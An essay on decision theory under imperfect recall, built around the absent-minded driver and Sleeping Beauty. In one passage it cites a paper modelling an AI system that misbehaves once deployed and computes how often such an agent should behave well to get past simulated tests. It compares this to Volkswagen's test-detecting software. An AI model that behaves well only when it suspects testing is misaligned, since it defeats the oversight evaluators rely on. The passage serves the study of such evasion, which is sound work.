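# Choosing a policy when you cannot tell which decision point you are at

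## The absent-minded driver and four ways to judge a policy

When an agent has to make several choices, decision theorists usually assume that it remembers what it has done and learned so far. But some agents face the same decision more than once and cannot tell whether they have faced it before, so they cannot plan to do one thing the first time and another the next. They can only choose a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the agent can recognise. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed since the 1990s about how such an agent should choose its policy and what makes one policy better than another.

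### The driver's problem

The standard example is the absent-minded driver, from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man sits in a bar late at night, planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second takes him home, with a payoff of 4. If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and spends the night in a motel at the end of the highway, with a payoff of 1. The two exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. He knows this while he is still in the bar. He has no memory aid, such as a mark on the dashboard, and for now he has no way to randomize his choice, such as tossing a coin.

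That leaves him two policies. If he always exits, he leaves the highway at the first intersection and gets 0. If he never exits, he ends up at the motel and gets 1. To get home, he would have to continue at the first intersection and exit at the second, but he cannot act differently at two places he cannot tell apart. The better policy is therefore never to exit.

Now he is on the road and comes to an intersection. He is following the plan never to exit, so his trip takes him through both intersections, and he gives each of them probability 1/2. (The two leading rules for forming such beliefs disagree about many other policies but agree on 1/2 here, as one can check from the formulas that Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, gives for both.) He compares his two actions:

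- exit now: 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2
- continue, as planned: 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 1

Exiting looks twice as good as the plan he made in the bar, although his preferences have not changed and he was certain from the start that he would reach an intersection.

If the driver acts on the sum, he leaves the highway at the first intersection, because he would have reasoned the same way there, and he gets 0 instead of the 2 he expected. The 2 can be explained with a hundred trips on which he never exits. These trips include two hundred arrivals at an intersection, a hundred at each. If one arrival is picked at random and he exits only there, the average payoff of the altered trip is 2. But if he exits at every intersection he reaches, all hundred trips end in the disastrous area.

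A driver who notices this cannot settle on a decision. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that if he infers that he would have exited at the first intersection, then he must be there now, and he does better to continue. But if he concludes that he should continue, he would also have continued earlier, so he can no longer infer that he is at the first intersection. At an intersection, he can improve on either of his two policies by changing only his present action. If his policy is never to exit, exiting just this once raises his expected payoff from 1 to 2. The gain is larger if his policy is always to exit, because he then knows that he is at the first intersection, and by continuing just once he would exit at the second and get 4 instead of 0.

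### Two principles in conflict

Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict here between two principles of rational choice. One is that an agent who has chosen the best plan need not check it again when acting, unless its information or preferences have changed. Neither has changed for the driver, so he should drive on. The other is that an agent should always maximise its expected payoff given its current beliefs, which means he should exit.

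People often abandon a plan because their tastes or information change. Someone who resolved to save may spend instead, because the temptation is stronger when the money is in hand. A traveller may turn back on hearing of a storm. The driver's tastes and information don't change between planning and acting. He only arrives at an intersection, as he expected to.

The argument that "he has learned nothing" may settle less than it seems to. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes a passenger with the same bad memory in a car he does not control. At each of the two intersections, the car exits with probability 1/2. At the start, his probability of reaching the end of the road is 1/4. At an intersection, he thinks he is twice as likely to be at the first as at the second, because the car always reaches the first but reaches the second only half the time. His probability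 of reaching the end has then risen to 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, even though he has received no news.

The shift matters for bets. A ticket that costs $30 and pays $100 if he reaches the end of the road loses $5 on average if he buys it at the start, but gains $3.33 on average by his estimate at an intersection. Because he cannot tell the intersections apart, he will buy a ticket at each one he reaches, which earns him $5 per trip on average because he holds two tickets whenever he reaches the end.

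So an agent's probabilities can change without new information. This removes one easy defence of sticking to the plan, but it doesn't show that the plan is wrong. Aumann and colleagues insist that the passenger's case is separate from the driver's. The passenger compares two different acts, buying a ticket at the start and buying one on the road, while the driver compares what he planned to do at an intersection with what he then does there. A passenger who plans at the start to buy a ticket at every intersection has no reason to drop that plan when he reaches one.

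Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that the driver faces a paradox. They accept that the considerations at the planning stage and at the moment of action differ, but find no inconsistency between them. Their defence relies on letting the driver randomise. With a suitable coin, his best policy is to exit with probability 1/3, which is worth 4/3 rather than 1. They doubted that the version without a coin held much interest. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, answer that rationality concerns choice from a given set of alternatives, which need not include random devices. They think the paradox keeps its full force without them. Schwarz sides with Piccione and Rubinstein, and on this narrow point they seem to be right. A driver without a coin still has to do something at the intersection, and a theory of rational choice ought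 to cover his choice.

### Trees, information sets and memory

Game theorists draw problems like this one as trees. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard definition, in which a decision tree starts from a single point and branches with each action. At some points the agent chooses the branch, and at others chance determines it with fixed probabilities. Every end point has a payoff. In the driver's tree, one branch from the first intersection ends with a payoff of 0, and the other leads to the second intersection, where the branches end with payoffs of 4 and 1.

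An information set is a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart and must therefore treat alike. The same actions must be available at every point in the group, or the agent could tell the points apart by its options. A policy (economists usually say "strategy") gives one set of action probabilities for the whole group. The driver has a single information set, which contains both intersections.

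An information set can contain several decision points even if the agent has forgotten nothing. This happens to a card player with an excellent memory who cannot see her opponent's hand. Imperfect recall means that the agent later lacks information it once had, including what it has already done. To test for it, Piccione and Rubinstein list, for each decision point, the information sets the agent has passed through and the actions it took there, in order, ending with its current information set. The agent has perfect recall exactly when all points in the same information set have identical lists. If I is the driver's information set, his list is (I) at the first intersection and (I, continue, I) at the second. The lists differ, so his recall is imperfect.

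Absent-mindedness is the kind of imperfect recall in which one course of events passes through the same information set more than once. Plain forgetfulness is milder. A man who forgets which of two drawers he hid a key in still knows that he has hidden it and is now looking for it. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) makes the same distinction, saying that an absent-minded agent cannot even remember whether it has made a decision before.

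A driver with a good memory can face this problem too. He may picture every intersection perfectly and still fail to work out that he is at the seventeenth. The agent may also be an organisation whose members share one goal, act at different times and cannot talk to each other, so they must all follow the same instructions. Tewolde and colleagues add current examples, including software that must delete personal data after use and AI systems being tested that must not be able to tell whether they are in a simulation or have been in one before.

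The driver's conflict cannot arise with perfect recall. Suppose an agent has made the best possible plan, but at some information set it reaches, a different continuation would do better. An agent that remembers its past could have included that continuation in its original plan. This would not affect what it does elsewhere, because it can always tell the points that come after that information set from all the others. The amended plan would then be better than the best plan, which is impossible. The converse also holds, so under perfect recall a policy is best in advance exactly when the agent has no better continuation at any information set it reaches.

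A driver who remembers which intersections he has passed plans to continue once and then exit, for a payoff of 4. At the first intersection, continuing is worth 4 and exiting 0; at the second, exiting is worth 4 and continuing 1, so he never wants to change his plan. Without memory, the argument fails at the step where the agent amends the plan, because he cannot plan to exit at the second intersection without also planning to exit at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein also construct a problem without absent-mindedness, in which an agent learns the outcome of a chance event, later forgets it, and comes to prefer something other than its best plan partway through.

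Their closing paper points out that the tree does not specify whether the agent has a planning stage or decides only when it acts, whether it can change its policy along the way, and do so more than once, or whether it has random devices. An analyst can ignore these questions when recall is perfect, because the best behaviour is the same whatever the answers, but for the driver different answers can lead to different advice.

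### From Kuhn to the 1997 symposium

The mathematician Harold Kuhn introduced the distinction between perfect and imperfect recall in a 1953 paper on games in tree form. Game theorists mostly excluded imperfect recall from their work after that. J. R. Isbell was an exception. In 1957 he interpreted the forgetful agent as an organisation of many members, and showed that randomising at the moment of action can beat every fixed plan only if the agent is absent-minded.

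Piccione and Rubinstein submitted their paper to the journal *Games and Economic Behavior* in September 1995. The journal printed it in July 1997 with a set of replies, most of which defended, with different arguments, the policy that is best in advance. In one reply, *More Absentmindedness*, the economist Barton Lipman (1997) remarked that the example seemed to have "touched a nerve", and found it hard to believe that one player and one information set could draw so much from so many people. In the issue's final reply, Piccione and Rubinstein wrote that they were still confused about the resolution.

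### Four criteria

Much of the disagreement is about what a good policy has to achieve. Four criteria run through it.

Ex ante expected utility is the expected payoff of a policy, calculated from the standpoint before the first decision. The policy that maximizes it is the one the agent should pick if it could choose once, in advance, for everything that follows. By this standard, the driver without a coin should never exit, because never exiting yields a payoff of 1 and always exiting yields 0. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) recommends this standpoint for teams and artificial agents in particular, arguing that such an agent should care about how its actions affect the payoff of the whole undertaking.

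A policy is locally self-ratifying when an agent partway through carrying it out, with the beliefs the policy induces, cannot raise its expected payoff by changing its action at the present point and nowhere else. Without a coin, the driver has no locally self-ratifying policy. Tewolde and colleagues study these policies in larger problems and call each one a "CDT equilibrium", after causal decision theory, the view that an agent should weigh only what its present act would cause.

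A policy or decision procedure is reflectively stable when an agent using it would not choose to replace it, given the power to do so. A new rule governs later choices as well as the current one, so stability depends on which choices the agent thinks the change would cover. Suppose the driver who never exits is at an intersection and considers switching to "always exit". If he thinks the switch covers this intersection and any later one but leaves the past unchanged, he expects 2 from it and switches. If he thinks it covers every intersection on the trip, including one he may already have passed, he expects 0 and keeps his rule.

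A method of choosing is simpler the less an agent has to assume, compute and remember to use it. The driver only has to compare two payoffs when he is in the bar. When he is at the intersection, he also needs probabilities for where he is and a view about what he does at the other intersection. A simple method can still be a bad one. "Always exit" is as easy to follow as "never exit", but it takes him to the disastrous area every time.

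## Describing the problem and computing the best policy in advance

In the bar, the driver had only two payoffs to compare because he had no coin to toss. With a coin, he has many more policies, and their value depends on when he tosses it. Computing his best policy therefore requires a fuller description of his situation, starting with what he can and cannot tell apart.

### What the agent can tell apart

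This choice can matter more than any other. A driver who can tell the two intersections apart gets 4, while one who cannot gets at most 4/3, as the calculation below shows. A single clue, such as a billboard only at the first exit, splits his information set in two and lets him get 4.

In the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, software in some of the company's diesel cars used a clue of this kind to detect emissions tests. The tests could predict how the cars would behave on the road only if the software could not tell a test from ordinary driving. Tewolde and colleagues cite the case in their 2026 paper because tests of AI systems in simulation depend on the same condition.

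If the driver could buy a memory aid, he would have to weigh its price against the value of remembering, 4 − 4/3 = 8/3.

When modelling a team, the analyst has to establish which messages its members can send each other. In their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein describe a battlefield where one officer can see the enemy and another commands the artillery. The observer may be unable to describe the enemy's position but still able to signal whether to fire. A tree that requires the artillery officer to act the same way whatever the observer has seen would then misrepresent the situation.

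Information sets cannot represent some kinds of forgetting. Suppose the driver would always recognise the first intersection, but at the second could not tell which of the two he had reached. No division of the two intersections into groups that look alike describes this driver, and Piccione and Rubinstein leave such cases to other kinds of models.

### One early coin or a fresh coin each time

Suppose the driver tosses a coin in the bar. If it lands heads, he will exit at every intersection, and if it lands tails, he will never exit. If the probability of heads is q, his expected payoff is q × 0 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q. This reaches its maximum of 1 only when q = 0, so tossing the coin is no better than deciding never to exit.

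Economists call a random choice among complete plans a mixed strategy. It cannot help any agent that acts alone, whatever its memory, because its payoff is an average of the payoffs of the plans it might select, which is never higher than the payoff of the best of those plans.

He could also toss a fair coin at each intersection and exit on heads. Half the time, he exits at the first intersection and gets 0. A quarter of the time, he continues once, then exits, reaches home and gets 4. The remaining quarter of the time, he continues twice, reaches the motel and gets 1. His expected payoff is 1/2 × 0 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 1 = 1.25.

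Tossing a coin at each intersection does better than tossing one in the bar because the driver must take different actions at the two intersections to get home. Separate tosses can come out differently, while a single toss in the bar commits him to the same action at both. Economists call a policy that randomises afresh at every decision point a behavioural strategy.

The two methods also differ in what the driver must remember. A driver who tossed his coin in the bar must remember on the road how it landed. Tewolde and colleagues leave mixed strategies out of their study because using one implies some form of memory. A driver who tosses a fresh coin at each intersection only has to know the rule for using it.

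The driver could also randomise both before he sets out and at each exit. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* describes agents that randomise once at the outset to decide which probabilities they will use later. For example, the driver might toss a coin in the bar to decide whether to take a fair coin along or never exit. This plan has an expected payoff of 1.125, halfway between 1.25 for taking the fair coin and 1 for never exiting, so he would do better to take the fair coin every time. Randomising at the outset matters more when several agents have opposed interests. With imperfect recall, such a game may have no equilibrium in behavioural strategies alone, and an early random choice can restore one.

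### Why fresh coins help only the absent-minded

Isbell showed that if an agent is not absent-minded, then for every policy that randomises there is a deterministic policy at least as good. Piccione and Rubinstein give a short proof that removes the randomness from one information set at a time.

If an agent never passes through the same information set twice in one course of events, it can do at least as well without randomising. When its behaviour everywhere else is held fixed, the action probabilities at one information set affect only the courses of events that pass through that set. Each of these passes through it once, so exactly one of those probabilities affects how likely it is. The expected payoff is therefore a fixed amount plus an average of one number per action, weighted by the action probabilities. This average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers, so the agent loses nothing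 by always taking the action with the largest number. It can do the same at each remaining information set where it randomises, without lowering its expected payoff at any step, until no randomness remains.

Suppose a man hides his key in one of two drawers and later forgets which. If he hides it in the left drawer with probability h and later opens the left drawer first with probability s, he finds it on the first attempt with probability hs + (1 − h)(1 − s). This is 1/2 if he tosses a fair coin both times. While he searches at random, both hiding places are equally good, so he can always hide the key on the left without lowering his chance of finding it. That chance is then s, and he raises it to 1 by making a habit of looking on the left first, even though he has forgotten where he put the key.

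The driver cannot follow this procedure. To get home, he must pass through his information set twice, continuing the first time and exiting the second. If he continues with probability p, he gets home with probability p(1 − p). This is zero if he always continues or always exits and positive for every p in between, so it is not a weighted average of its values under those two policies.

Piccione and Rubinstein also prove a converse: for every tree with absent-mindedness, there are payoffs that make some randomised policy better than all deterministic ones. In such a tree, some path passes through the same information set twice, and the agent can take a different action on the second visit. Suitable payoffs are 1 at an end point reached this way and 0 everywhere else. A policy that gives every action some probability will sometimes reach that end point, while a deterministic policy never will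 because it takes the same action on both visits.

The converse holds for some payoffs but not all. If the motel were worth 4 and home only 1, the driver should never exit, and flipping a coin would not help him however bad his memory was.

*Characterizations of Perfect Recall* proves that early randomising is at least as powerful as fresh randomising whenever there is no absent-mindedness, even if the agent's recall is otherwise imperfect. Such an agent never needs more than one coin toss per information set, so it can toss all its coins in advance and look up each result when it gets there. Since an early random choice cannot beat the best fixed plan, fresh coins can't either without absent-mindedness. The driver would need two results for his one information set, and at an intersection he would not know which to use.

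McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, reach a related conclusion from the opposite direction, starting with a system's behaviour and asking whether some goal and environment would make it the only best policy. If every policy is available, such a goal and environment exist exactly when the behaviour is deterministic. If only policies without memory are available, a randomised policy can also be the only best one, as in their example from the absent-minded driver. Explaining random behaviour as the only best way to pursue a goal therefore requires assuming some limit on the agent, such as limited memory.

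### The payoff as a polynomial

To compute the ex ante expected utility of a policy, list every end point of the tree. For each one, multiply the probabilities of all the steps that lead to it, then multiply the result by its payoff, and add up the products. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, write this as

U(policy) = Σ (payoff at end point z) × (product of the probabilities on the path to z),

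where the sum runs over all end points z. The probabilities of chance events are fixed numbers, so the only unknowns are the action probabilities that the agent chooses. The result is a polynomial in those unknowns.

For the driver there is one unknown, the probability p of continuing:

| Result | Probability | Payoff | Probability at p = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disastrous area | 1 − p | 0 | 1/3 |
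| Home | p(1 − p) | 4 | 2/9 |
| Motel | p² | 1 | 4/9 |

The expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². Its slope is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, where the payoff is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. The curve is concave, so this is the maximum. The driver should therefore exit with probability 1 − p = 1/3 at each intersection.

He still gets home on only two trips in nine and ends up in the disastrous area on three in nine. He could have a safe night at the motel instead, but the payoffs already account for how bad the disastrous area is for him, and given those payoffs, the chance of getting home is worth the risk.

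The same polynomial equals 4/3 − 3(p − 2/3)², so an error in p lowers the payoff by three times the square of the error. A fair coin is off by 1/6, which lowers his payoff by 1/12, so he loses little by using one if he has nothing better. At p = 1/3 he is off by 1/3 and his payoff falls to 1, the same as if he never exited.

The degree of the polynomial is at most the largest number of decisions the agent may have to make in one course of events. In their 2026 paper, Tewolde and colleagues give an example with three indistinguishable points, in which the agent gets 10 for continuing twice and then exiting, 1 for continuing three times, and nothing otherwise. If it continues with probability p at each point, its expected payoff is 10p²(1 − p) + p³ = 10p² − 9p³. This reaches its maximum of about 1.83 at p = 20/27, or about 0.74, while the best deterministic policy yields 1.

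With several information sets, the polynomial has a group of unknowns for each. In an example from the 2023 paper by Tewolde and colleagues, the agent chooses among three actions at one information set, taking two of them with probabilities l and r, and between two actions at another, with probabilities x and 1 − x. Its payoff is 5lrx + r(1 − x). This is linear in x, so the agent doesn't need to randomise at the second information set, just as in Isbell's proof. If it sets x = 1, its payoff is 5lr, which reaches a maximum of 5/4 when l and r are both 1/2. If it sets x = 0, it gets at most 1. So the best policy randomises only at the first information set.

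Tewolde and colleagues also show that one can turn any polynomial in such probabilities into a decision problem with imperfect recall. Finding the best policy in advance is therefore as hard, in general, as maximising such a polynomial. The best policy is easy to find in the driver's problem but can be very hard to find in large problems.

### Other payoffs and longer roads

Let the first exit be worth a, the second exit b and the end of the road c. The expected payoff is then

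a(1 − p) + bp(1 − p) + cp² = a + (b − a)p − (b − c)p².

Its slope is (b − a) − 2(b − c)p, and setting this to zero gives

p = (b − a) / (2(b − c)).

This is the best policy when the second exit is worth more than the first (b > a) and the end of the road is worth less than the average of the two exits (c < (a + b)/2). The expected payoff is then a + (b − a)²/(4(b − c)).

Both conditions can be understood by considering small changes in policy. Suppose that the driver always exits and considers continuing with a very small probability. On the rare trips where he continues, he almost certainly exits at the next intersection and gets b instead of a, so the change raises his expected payoff if b > a. Suppose instead that he never exits and considers exiting with a very small probability at each intersection. He is about equally likely to exit at the first, where he gets a instead of c, and at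 the second, where he gets b instead of c. The change raises his expected payoff if the average of a and b is more than c.

If either condition fails, the best p is 0 or 1, so he needs no coin. When b > a but c is at least the average of a and b, he should never exit. When b is no greater than a, he should always exit if a > c and never exit if c > a.

| First exit (a) | Second exit (b) | End of road (c) | Best p | Expected payoff |
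|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 7/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the third row, the motel is worth 2, which is good enough that the driver should stop trying to get home. The fourth row is a variant that Schwarz mentions, with a second motel at the first exit. The worst outcome is then a motel, so the driver exits more often than in the original problem.

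Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that the story becomes more realistic if the driver has to find the seventeenth intersection. Suppose exit 17 has a payoff of 1 and every other outcome has a payoff of 0. The driver has to continue sixteen times and then exit, so if he continues with probability p at each intersection, his expected payoff is p¹⁶(1 − p). The derivative, 16p¹⁵ − 17p¹⁶, is zero at p = 16/17, so he should exit with probability 1/17 at each intersection. On a long enough road, he would then exit at the seventeenth intersection on average.

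His chance of success is (16/17)¹⁶ × 1/17, or about 2.2%. He would be certain to succeed if he could count, but since he can't, every deterministic policy gives him no chance, and so does any coin he tosses in the bar. The bias of the coin he tosses at each exit matters much more on this road than on the short one. A fair coin would take him to the right exit about once in 131,000 trips.

### Forgetful agents outside the car

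A team with limited communication counts as a single forgetful agent, but Tewolde and colleagues note that this agent need not be absent-minded. If it isn't, Isbell's result implies that the planner can give each member fixed instructions. Randomising becomes useful when several members have to follow the same instructions and the team does better if they act differently. This can happen in Isbell's own interpretation, an organisation that keeps its instructions simple.

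Distributed software often runs the same instructions on every device. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) describe a system that recommends content on many people's phones. The phones run for a day without communicating before they report back, and the designer wants to learn which content people like. Under a deterministic policy, every user sees the same thing and the designer learns very little. Randomizing helps, as an example with two phones and two kinds of content shows. Suppose the designer scores 1 when the phones show different content and 0 otherwise. If each phone independently shows the first kind with probability p, the expected score is 2p(1 − p), which is 1/2 when each phone tosses a fair coin. If the designer instead tosses a single coin for both phones, they always show the same content and the score is 0.

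The same approach can apply to copies of one program that different users run in different settings. The copies share code but not information, so a designer who cares about their joint results can treat them as a single forgetful agent.

Other programs are designed to forget. In a hypothetical example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, which the 2023 paper repeats, an AI system takes over a car when the human driver makes a serious mistake. To decide what to do next, the system has to estimate how good the driver usually is, but it is not allowed to store information about the driver, so it cannot determine whether it has taken over before.

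The 2026 paper gives a medical example in which a program looks for suitable blood donors and must delete what it learns about everyone who turns out to be unsuitable. The paper models this as a search that resembles the game Battleship, in which the program stores its hits but not its misses. After a miss, the program has the same information as before, so a deterministic policy would choose the same unsuitable candidate in every remaining round. The program therefore has to randomise its search.

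The problem is harder when developers test an agent in simulation, because the agent may not want what the tester wants. In a simple example from the same paper, an AI system gets 10 for misbehaving once deployed and 1 for behaving well. The tester may first run up to two simulated tests, and the agent gets 0 if it misbehaves in a test. It can't tell a test from deployment, so it behaves well with the same probability g in both.

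Suppose the tester runs each of two possible tests with probability 4/5, and deploys the agent as soon as a test is skipped or both are over. If the agent behaves well with probability g, it reaches deployment with probability 0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g² and has an expected payoff of 10 − 9g once there. Its overall expected payoff is the product of these, which peaks at about 2.43 when g ≈ 0.55, compared with 2 for always misbehaving and 1 for always behaving well. By its own payoffs, which are not the tester's, the agent's best policy in advance is thus to behave well slightly more than half the time, although it would never do so if there were no tests.

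### The case for judging from the start

The advance calculation compares exactly the policies that an agent can carry out. The driver can use a suitable coin to implement any value of p between 0 and 1, but he cannot choose to exit only at the second intersection. Other ways of framing his problem allow such options. In the 1997 symposium, Itzhak Gilboa modelled the driver as two separate agents, each equally likely to act first. Piccione and Rubinstein pointed out in reply that this game has an equilibrium in which one agent exits and the other continues. Its expected payoff is 2, which no policy can give the driver.

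It also ranks these policies by their consequences. On nine hundred trips with p = 2/3, the driver should expect about two hundred nights at home and four hundred at the motel, for a total payoff of 1,200. No other value of p gives a higher total on average. The ranking also covers inferior policies, which Schwarz stresses is useful if the driver has only a few coins to choose from or has to pay for them. A driver without a coin should give up at most 1/4 of a unit of payoff for a fair one, and at most a further 1/12 to exchange it for one that gives p = 2/3.

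The calculation doesn't require any view about where on the road the driver is. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that in standard expected utility theory, the uncertain facts must not depend on what the agent chooses. Whether the driver is at the second intersection does depend on his choice, because he only gets there by continuing at the first. The calculation avoids this difficulty because, in the bar, he is uncertain only about how his coins will land. Although Piccione and Rubinstein presented the example as a paradox, they call commitment to the policy that is best in advance "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

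The driver does not have to remember what he decided. In a post on the forum LessWrong about the 1997 paper by Aumann, Hart and Perry, Wei Dai asks why they did not consider simply having the driver remember or recompute the plan at each intersection and then carry it out. The driver still knows the payoffs when he is on the road, so he can repeat the calculation and get 2/3 again.

The obvious objection is that he is no longer in the bar. If he has already passed the first intersection, the disastrous area is behind him and exiting now would be worth 4. Even if he keeps to p = 2/3, the rest of the trip from the second intersection is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. So unless he is certain that he is at the first, he now values the same policy at more than 4/3. Grove and Halpern, in another paper from the symposium, illustrate this with an offer of 4/3 to call off the trip, which the driver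 would think fair in the bar but refuse at an intersection. His opinion of the best policy can change too. Piccione and Rubinstein show that if he could choose p again for the rest of the trip, he would keep 2/3 only if he were sure he had not passed an intersection yet.

Defenders of the plan reply that he has learned nothing unexpected. He could have predicted in the bar that he would value the trip more highly at an intersection. If that prediction did not change his choice in the bar, it is hard to see why it should do so on the road.

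This reply is not enough, because Aumann and colleagues showed with their forgetful passenger that an absent-minded agent's probabilities can change without any news. But the defender can add that the driver's options have not changed. The intersections look the same to him, so any reasoning that persuades him at one would also persuade him at the other. If he reconsiders, he therefore ends up with a single value of p for the whole trip, and every value other than 2/3 is worth less than 4/3. For example, a driver who decides on the road to exit two times in three (p = 1/3) gets 1 on average. A commenter on Dai's post explains that the trip can still look better from an intersection because a driver who passes both intersections can evaluate the trip twice but receives only one payoff.

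I find no gap in this argument as long as the driver's choice settles what he does at both intersections.

A driver who thinks he controls only his present action can still object to following a plan made in advance. He wants to compare exiting with continuing at his current intersection, and the better choice depends on how likely he is to be at the first one. An agent that never had a planning stage can also ask why it should follow a plan it never made.

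## Assigning probabilities to the point you may be at

To decide whether to exit now or continue, the driver needs a probability for being at the first intersection. An agent normally finds such a probability by conditioning, as a card player can after glimpsing an opponent's ace. It takes its earlier probabilities, drops the possibilities that its new information rules out, and scales up the rest until they add up to 1. The driver cannot find the probability this way.

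### Why conditioning gives no answer

In the bar, the driver knows that he will certainly reach the first intersection and will reach the second with probability p, the probability that he continues. If he applies Bayes' formula, he divides each of these probabilities by the probability of reaching at least one intersection, which is 1. He gets 1 for the first intersection and p for the second, which add up to more than 1. The formula only works for possibilities that exclude each other, and every trip that reaches the second intersection has also passed through the first.

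Complete trips are mutually exclusive, so the driver can condition on them. But all three possible trips pass through an intersection, so arriving at an intersection rules none of them out. He still needs a rule for turning the probabilities of trips into probabilities of being at each intersection.

Where he may be also depends on the policy he is assessing. If he always exits, he can only be at the first intersection, but if he never exits, every trip includes both. Piccione and Rubinstein want to know whether a policy still looks good while the agent is carrying it out, so they use the beliefs that policy would produce.

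This leaves open what the driver should believe while he considers a change. Suppose he has been following p = 2/3 and is thinking of switching to p = 1/3. Piccione and Rubinstein keep the beliefs that go with 2/3, since his past behaviour is settled. Schwarz calls this a mistake. He argues that the reasoning that leads the driver to 1/3 now would also have led him to 1/3 at an earlier intersection, so the driver's beliefs about where he is should change with his choice.

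### The thirding and halving rules

Piccione and Rubinstein propose two rules. Under the thirding rule, which they call consistency, the probability of being at a decision point h is

P(at h) = P(h) / Σ P(h′),

where P(h) is the probability that the agent passes through h under its policy, and the sum runs over all points h′ in the same information set. The sum is the expected number of visits to the set, which is why it can be greater than 1. The driver makes one visit to the first intersection and on average p visits to the second, so his probability of being at the first is 1/(1 + p).

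The halving rule, which they call Z-consistency, starts from complete courses of events:

P(at h) = Σ [P(z) / n(z)] / P(information set reached).

The sum covers every end point z that the agent reaches through h, and n(z) is the number of visits to the information set on the way to z. The driver takes the first exit with probability 1 − p, and all of that probability goes to the first intersection. With probability p he continues and visits both intersections, so each gets p/2. His probability of being at the first is then (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2.

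On 900 trips with p = 2/3, the driver arrives at the first intersection 900 times and at the second 600 times. If someone picks one of these 1500 arrivals at random, the probability that it is at the first intersection is 900/1500 = 3/5, as under thirding. If they instead pick a trip at random and then one of the arrivals on that trip, the probability is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, as under halving.

| Probability of continuing (p) | First intersection, thirding | First intersection, halving |
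|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 5/6 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Thirding and halving agree when the driver never randomises. When he does, halving gives the first intersection a higher probability than thirding does. The difference is p(1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), which is never more than about 0.09. The disagreement can matter more on a longer road. If the driver has to find the last of seventeen exits and continues with probability 16/17 at each, his probability of being at the last exit is about 3.5% under thirding and 2.2% under halving.

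Tewolde and colleagues restate thirding and halving in a common form, which makes it easier to see where they differ. Both rules divide the weight of a course of events evenly among its visits to the information set. Under thirding, a course's weight also increases with its number of visits, while under halving it only matters whether the course contains any visits.

If no course of events visits the information set twice, both rules reduce to ordinary conditioning. A man who hid his key in the left drawer with probability h, and has forgotten where he put it, assigns probability h to the left drawer under either rule. Neither rule applies to an information set that the agent never reaches under its policy.

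### Sleeping Beauty

The names "thirding" and "halving" come from a puzzle about a coin. Halpern's *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* discusses the philosopher Adam Elga's 2000 version. Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking, they give her a drug that makes her forget it. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads?

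Piccione and Rubinstein had already analyzed a decision problem with this structure in 1997. Beauty may be in one of three situations: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, or Tuesday after tails. Thirding assigns each a probability of 1/3. Halving assigns 1/2 to Monday after heads and 1/4 to each of the others.

Schwarz points out that a driver who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to exit is in much the same position as Sleeping Beauty. He may be at the first intersection and about to exit, at the first and about to continue, or already at the second. He tosses his coin after he reaches the first intersection, while Beauty's may be tossed before she wakes, but most writers on the puzzle think the timing makes no difference.

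The argument for 1/2 is that Beauty learns nothing new by waking. On Sunday she gave heads a probability of 1/2, and she already knew that she would wake at least once however the coin landed.

The usual argument for 1/3 is that if the researchers repeat the experiment many times, about a third of all wakings follow heads. Elga added an argument that doesn't rely on repeating the experiment. He thought that if Beauty learned it was Monday, she should regard heads and tails as equally likely, so Monday after heads and Monday after tails must be equally likely before she learns it. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday or Tuesday. All three situations are therefore equally likely, and heads has probability 1/3.

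Halpern doubts the claim about Monday. After heads, any waking must be on Monday, while after tails it is on Monday only half the time, so Monday looks like evidence for heads. If Beauty starts from 1/2, Bayes' formula gives

P(heads, given Monday) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3.

He grants that this argument assumes 1/2, so it can't support 1/2 as the answer on waking. It only shows that Elga's premise isn't obvious. But 2/3 is hard to accept in a version of the story where the researchers toss the coin on Monday evening. Beauty would then know that it was Monday and that a fair coin was still to be tossed, yet be 2/3 confident that it would land heads.

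A defender of halving can avoid this by applying the rule again once someone has told her the day. She is then in a new information set, and if the researchers are as likely to tell her after heads as after tails, the rule gives heads 1/2 there too. This is why the view is called "double halving". However, her second answer doesn't follow from her first by conditioning. Before she heard the news, she gave 1/2 to Monday after heads and 1/4 to Monday after tails, so conditioning on Monday would give heads 2/3. Halpern thinks Elga's argument depends on this difference between the probability of heads given that it is Monday and its probability once Beauty has learned that it is Monday.

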